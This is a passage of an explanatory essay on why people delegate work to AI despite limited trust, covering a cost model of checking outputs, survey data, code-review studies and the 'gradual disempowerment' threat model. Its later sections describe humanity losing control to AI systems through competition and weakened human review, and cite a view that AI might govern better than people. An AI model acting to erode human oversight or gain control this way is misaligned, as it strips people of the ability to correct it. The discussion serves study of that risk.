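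She could also use the draft without checking it. Let L be the loss, in minutes, from an error that nobody notices. Her average loss is then (1 − p)L. If the tool is right 80% of the time, that is less than 27 minutes as long as L is under 135. Maria should skip the check if an error would take her an hour to correct, but not if it would take a day.

| How often the AI is right | Average cost with checking | Skipping the check is cheaper if an unnoticed error costs less than |
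|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 50% | 45 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 135 minutes |
| 95% | 18 minutes | 6 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 26 hours |

Neither choice requires unconditional trust. If Maria checks, she can save time even with a tool she expects to be wrong more often than right. If she expects 80% of summaries to be right and skips the check, she accepts errors in one out of five because they do little harm. She might still refuse to let the same tool draft a contract.

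### When the assumptions fail

Real checks miss some errors. Suppose the tool is still right 80% of the time, but Maria's check catches only 70% of its errors. On average, she now spends 15 minutes checking and 8.4 minutes rewriting the drafts she rejects, and loses 0.06L to the errors she misses. If an unnoticed error would lose her more than about ten hours, she does better to write the summary herself. With perfect checking, delegating saved time however much harm an error could do. A weaker check is also less useful, so she should now skip it when an unnoticed error would lose her less than 167 minutes, up from 135.

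People often don't know how much harm an error would do. If Maria thinks she would lose 60 minutes to an error and would really lose 600, she skips the check and loses 120 minutes on average, instead of the 27 she would lose by checking. Someone who asks a chatbot about a cough has the same problem, because she can't tell how much harm a wrong answer would do until she knows what is causing the cough.

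Other people may bear most of the loss from an error. Suppose an error takes up 60 minutes of Maria's time and 540 minutes of a client's. If Maria skips the check, she loses 12 minutes on average, less than with any other option, but she and the client together lose 120. Something similar happens in software development. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Developers complained that colleagues who write code with AI often take too little responsibility for it, which leaves more work for reviewers.

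Finally, the model assumes that Maria could write the summary herself. Someone who can't read Japanese would need years to learn enough to translate a letter, so even an unreliable translation may be worth having. But they also can't check the translation. The people who gain most from delegating a task are often those least able to tell whether the AI has done it well.

### Trusting AI with some tasks

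If people reason roughly as the model assumes, they should hand over tasks that are easy to check or where errors do little harm, and keep the rest. Surveys largely support this. About two-thirds of Americans would trust AI to compare prices, but only one in ten would trust it to make financial decisions automatically. Developers most often trust AI's output when they can easily verify it.

People also divide single decisions between humans and AI. Gillespie and colleagues asked respondents how humans and AI should share managerial decisions such as hiring, promotions and pay rises. The largest group, 45%, wanted humans to have three-quarters of the say and AI one quarter. Another 29% preferred an even split, 14% wanted no AI involvement, and only 12% wanted AI to have most or all of the say.

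Developers make a similar division when they review code. They seem to trust AI to find a faulty line but not to judge whether the company needs the code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as whether a change is well designed and what it is meant to achieve, while 14% disagreed. Some of those interviewed said they could leave AI to fix many small defects, but 56% of those surveyed said they now spend more effort verifying that a change solves the right problem.

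Much delegation is consistent with limited trust because people hand AI the tasks they trust it to do. But this selective trust can't explain why some people also use AI for tasks they don't trust it with. For example, 9% of American adults had asked AI about their physical health despite having little or no trust in its health information.

### Convenience and the lack of alternatives

In the model, w can include money, waiting and embarrassment as well as time. It is high for a patient who can't afford a doctor, and for a student who is stuck at 2 a.m. or afraid of looking foolish in front of a teaching assistant. Both may sensibly use a chatbot even if they think poorly of it.

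Pal and colleagues argue that telling students how uncertain AI's answers are may not reduce their reliance on it if they use it because it is private and always available. They suggest letting students ask teaching staff questions anonymously. The direct evidence that privacy and convenience drive students' use is so far eight interviews, but a university could test this by offering the anonymous service to a randomly chosen half of its students. If those students used AI less while trusting it just as much, privacy and convenience must have driven some of their use.

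Using AI can also make people less able to do a task themselves. Gillespie and colleagues found that, among employees who use AI at work, 49% at least sometimes rely on it to do a task instead of learning how to do it themselves, and 43% at least sometimes feel they could not complete their work without it. Someone who stops practising a task becomes slower at it, which raises w, and probably gets worse at spotting mistakes. Delegation then looks more attractive even if the AI has not improved. We can't tell from the survey how often people lose skills this way, because some of these employees may never have had them.

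### Employers' targets and the fear of falling behind

Some employers give workers little choice about using AI. Shopify, which makes software for running online shops, has made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year. The company measured progress by the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) that it merged into its code per engineer.

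The researchers analysed about 196,000 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. When the officer announced the goal, many developers started using AI, but output barely changed. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more, so the company came close to its target only in the tenth month. An employer can apparently get people to start using AI quickly, but much of the change in their work comes later.

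The company's target rewarded merged code regardless of how carefully anyone had reviewed it. Each reviewer ended up handling about twice as many pull requests, and automated tools soon reviewed a larger share of them than people did. When people reviewed changes, they increasingly approved them without comment. By the end of the study, the company was not reversing or repairing merged code more often than before, so lighter review had not produced more visible faults.

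He and colleagues did not measure trust, so some reviewers may have commented less because they thought the code was good. The company was also unusually keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited access to it. But reviewers with twice as much work have a reason to read less closely whatever they think of AI, so approval without comments is weak evidence of trust.

Employees' own worries can also push them to use AI. In the 47-country study, 48% of employees were concerned about being left behind if they did not use AI at work (56% in emerging economies and 42% in advanced ones). Employees who felt more strain at work were also more likely to use AI carelessly or inappropriately, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

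Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to compare what predicts how often employees use AI with what predicts how critically they engage with it, for example by checking its output or considering its limitations. The table shows the weight of each predictor. A negative weight means the predictor is associated with less use or less critical engagement.

| Predictor | How often employees use AI | How critically they engage with it |
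|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Employer's strategy, culture and support for AI | 0.23 | Not listed as a key predictor |
| Benefits to performance | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Employer's rules and monitoring | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trust in AI at work | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Negative effects, such as stress | −0.05 | 0.06 |

After controlling for the other factors, trust hardly predicts how often employees use AI, but it predicts how closely they examine the results. This is close to what the decision model predicts, since a person with modest trust can still delegate a task and check the result. However, trust may affect use indirectly, for example by encouraging people to learn about AI. The literacy measure also relies partly on people's ratings of their own knowledge, which are a poor guide to what they know.

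An employer's support predicts AI use more than four times as strongly as trust does. But employers' orders can't explain most AI use at work. Employees are more likely to use free public tools than tools their employer provides, and 56% of those who use AI at work have done so without knowing whether it was allowed. Many evidently started on their own initiative, because AI saved them effort or they feared that colleagues who used it would get ahead.

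### Does attention fade?

Another explanation is that people start by checking everything and stop after a long run of correct outputs. Their initial trust would then be a poor predictor of how they use AI a year later. The link between trusting AI and engaging with it less critically fits this account, but checking less could also increase trust, because someone who rarely checks sees few of the AI's mistakes.

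Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If Maria's tool is right 99% of the time, she would spend 25 hours checking 100 summaries to find one error. If she would lose only a day to that error, she saves time by not checking. She would be careless to keep skipping the check when she moves on to contracts, or when a new version of the tool turns out to be less accurate. A record of her approving 100 drafts in a row can't show whether checking less was reasonable or careless. Neither can the near-universal approvals that users gave Anthropic's coding agent before the company changed its default.

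It is also easy to exaggerate how often people skip checks. In the 47-country study, 66% of employees had relied on AI's output without evaluating it, but that includes 24% who had done so only rarely. The other 42% had done so at least sometimes.

People may also check less because there is too much to check. Newman and colleagues found that more and larger code changes, together with pressure to be productive, can tire reviewers and lead them to skim or skip reviews. Developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. Reviewers who are short of time and energy may check less even if the AI's code keeps failing.

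An experiment could test whether reviewers miss errors because their attention fades or because they have too much work. Researchers would keep the reviewers' workload constant and plant errors in it at random. If reviewers missed more of the errors that followed a long run of correct outputs, a growing workload could not be the cause.

### Defaults set by suppliers

People sometimes hand tasks to AI without deciding to. Search engines put AI summaries above their results, so people read them without asking for them. When Anthropic changed its agent's default so that users no longer had to approve each action, programmers who never opened their settings began letting the agent act more freely. Neither group had to weigh the tradeoffs or change their minds about AI.

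Defaults explain some AI use, but it is hard to say how much. More Americans read AI search summaries than use chatbots, which suggests that defaults reach people who would not seek AI out. But people have to open a chatbot to use it, so defaults can't explain why about half of adults do. A supplier could measure the effect of defaults by assigning different ones to new users at random and recording how many users changed them.

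### Good for me, bad for society

People can also think AI is useful to them but harmful overall. In November 2025, NORC asked Americans what AI would do to US society over the next 20 years. Fifty-four percent expected it to make society worse, and 37% expected it to make society better. Daily users were the most optimistic, but 31% expected AI to make society worse, as did 47% of weekly users and 63% of occasional users. Weighted by group size, these figures imply that nearly half of the people who use AI in their personal lives think it will make society worse.

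People who are pessimistic about AI's effect on society may still use it because giving it up would put them at a disadvantage and change almost nothing for anyone else. A graduate who stops using AI to write job applications spends longer on each one, while employers go on automating entry-level jobs. NORC did not ask whether people found AI good for them personally, so this motive is inferred from their continued use.

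The same reasoning explains how people can use AI and still want the law to restrain it. One person's refusal to use AI has little effect, but a law would also bind her competitors. Across the 47 countries, 70% of people told Gillespie and colleagues that AI needs regulation, and only 43% thought current laws were adequate. Distrust of AI may therefore affect what people want from governments even when it does not change their use of AI.

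### Where distrust does stop people

People who trust AI less also tend to use it less. NORC found that 43% of people who never use AI have no trust in it at all, compared with 2% of daily users. NORC's figures imply that about 82% of people with no trust at all never use AI, compared with 45% of those with "not much" trust and 15% of those with some or a lot.

More than half of the people with "not much" trust therefore use AI anyway, as the decision model would suggest. People who think a chatbot is right half the time can still gain from it if they can check its answers, unlike those who think it is almost never right or who object to it on principle.

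Distrust may not cause all of this non-use, since income could affect both trust and use. Among people in households earning less than $30,000 a year, 35% had no trust in AI's information, compared with 11% of those in households earning at least $100,000. People with lower incomes may also have jobs in which AI is less useful.

People can also avoid AI without strongly distrusting it. Gillespie and colleagues asked the few students who did not use AI in their studies for their reasons. Fifty-five percent said they preferred to work without it, 34% said the tools were unhelpful or unnecessary, and 31% said it would harm their learning. A student who wants to learn to write essays has a reason to avoid even a perfectly reliable chatbot.

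### Competition and gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that many decisions to hand single tasks to AI, each reasonable on its own, could together leave humanity with little control over its economies, cultures and governments. They think this could happen even if no AI system plots to seize power and nobody decides to trust AI with that control.

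Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike, and partly because the institutions depend on human work. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and military service, for example, has a reason to educate them and keep their support. If AI did most of the work, people would have less income to spend and little leverage from strikes, and the government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention.

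Competition would drive the handover. Suppose two insurers use the same AI system to assess claims. One has an employee check every decision and the other does not, and customers bear most of the cost of mistakes. The second insurer can charge less. If customers choose by price, the first has to drop its checks or lose business, even if its managers still distrust the system. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to face this disadvantage as AI improves, and governments to feel the same pressure from rival states.

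They also describe how one handover encourages the next. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying against rules that would protect workers. Firms and individuals may stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which leaves fewer people able to do the work or supervise it. The employees who let AI do a task instead of learning it could be an early, small example.

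The company in He and colleagues' study shows what a first step might look like. Its leaders wanted more code, and as the amount of code grew, automated review replaced some human review. But those leaders chose to push AI, so the change did not come from competition alone, and people still approved much of the code. Some companies have deliberately gone further. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that humans must not review code. Someone there decided to trust the system, at least for that job.

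### Can people stop or reverse it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that speeds the process up. People have resisted technologies that threatened them. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge because their laws and institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict a global and permanent loss of control.

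Resistance makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't always succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state with AI-powered surveillance and policing could predict unrest and shut it down, and would no longer depend on police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order.

How easily people can reverse a handover depends on what they have given up. An individual can usually do it at once, but an organisation may find it harder. If the company that doubled its output went back to having people read every change closely, its reviewers would have twice as much code to read, or it would have to slow down. Jedlička himself describes how sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others can lock a society into a choice. An insurer can return to human checking within a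 week if it still employs claims assessors, but if it dismissed them five years ago, it would have to train new ones first.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic about reversal. It argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help, and that their incentive to respond grows as they lose more. It also argues that power is far more likely to end up with a small group of people than to be lost by everyone. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and other assets. If they had honest AI systems, those systems would warn them that they were losing control, and the few people in charge of leading companies and states could agree to stop.

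This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is less comforting for most people, who own few assets. A worker who has lost her wages and political influence gains little if a few executives keep theirs. The essay accepts that competition could concentrate power in this way without anyone trying to seize it.

It also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all. People are often selfish and incompetent, so an AI system that reliably pursued human interests might govern better than they do, and refusing to hand over control could be a serious mistake. Whether to hand over control then depends largely on whether anyone can tell that a system is reliable. Maria can check a summary against the report, but there is nothing comparable to check a decade of economic policy against.

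Some institutions already set limits on the use of AI. Guidelines from Debian, a free operating system, and OWASP, an organisation that works on software security, require a person to review every code change. Rules also affect how fast driverless taxis spread. In the survey of employees, workplace rules and monitoring were associated with slightly less use of AI and slightly more critical engagement, which is what such measures should achieve.

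Banning AI at work may not stop employees from misusing it. Gillespie and colleagues found that breaches such as uploading company information to public AI tools were most common among employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy. These figures don't show that bans increase misuse, because they cover only employees who use AI and so leave out everyone who obeyed a ban. An employer may also have introduced the ban because staff were already misusing the tools.

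A follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, replies to people who expect one institution to keep another in check. It accepts that states can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but argues that all three would depend less on people at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a government that taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their wages. The payments solve the economic problem, but people now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The example shows how regulation could fail, but it doesn't show that it must. Citizens could set rules while their votes and jobs still give them bargaining power, and most already say they want rules.

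Most delegation today is also partial. People mainly use chatbots to look things up, and the share of whole tasks they hand over has not risen steadily. This counts against any claim that the handover is already far along. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on what happens once AI can do most work better and more cheaply than people can.

They also propose checking whether it is happening, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money the systems spend without supervision. Another measure is the share of national income that goes to workers, which has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. Their economic argument would look much weaker if AI took over many more tasks and that share held steady. A large fall in the share, alongside a rise in unsupervised spending, would support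 the argument, whatever people told pollsters about their trust in AI.
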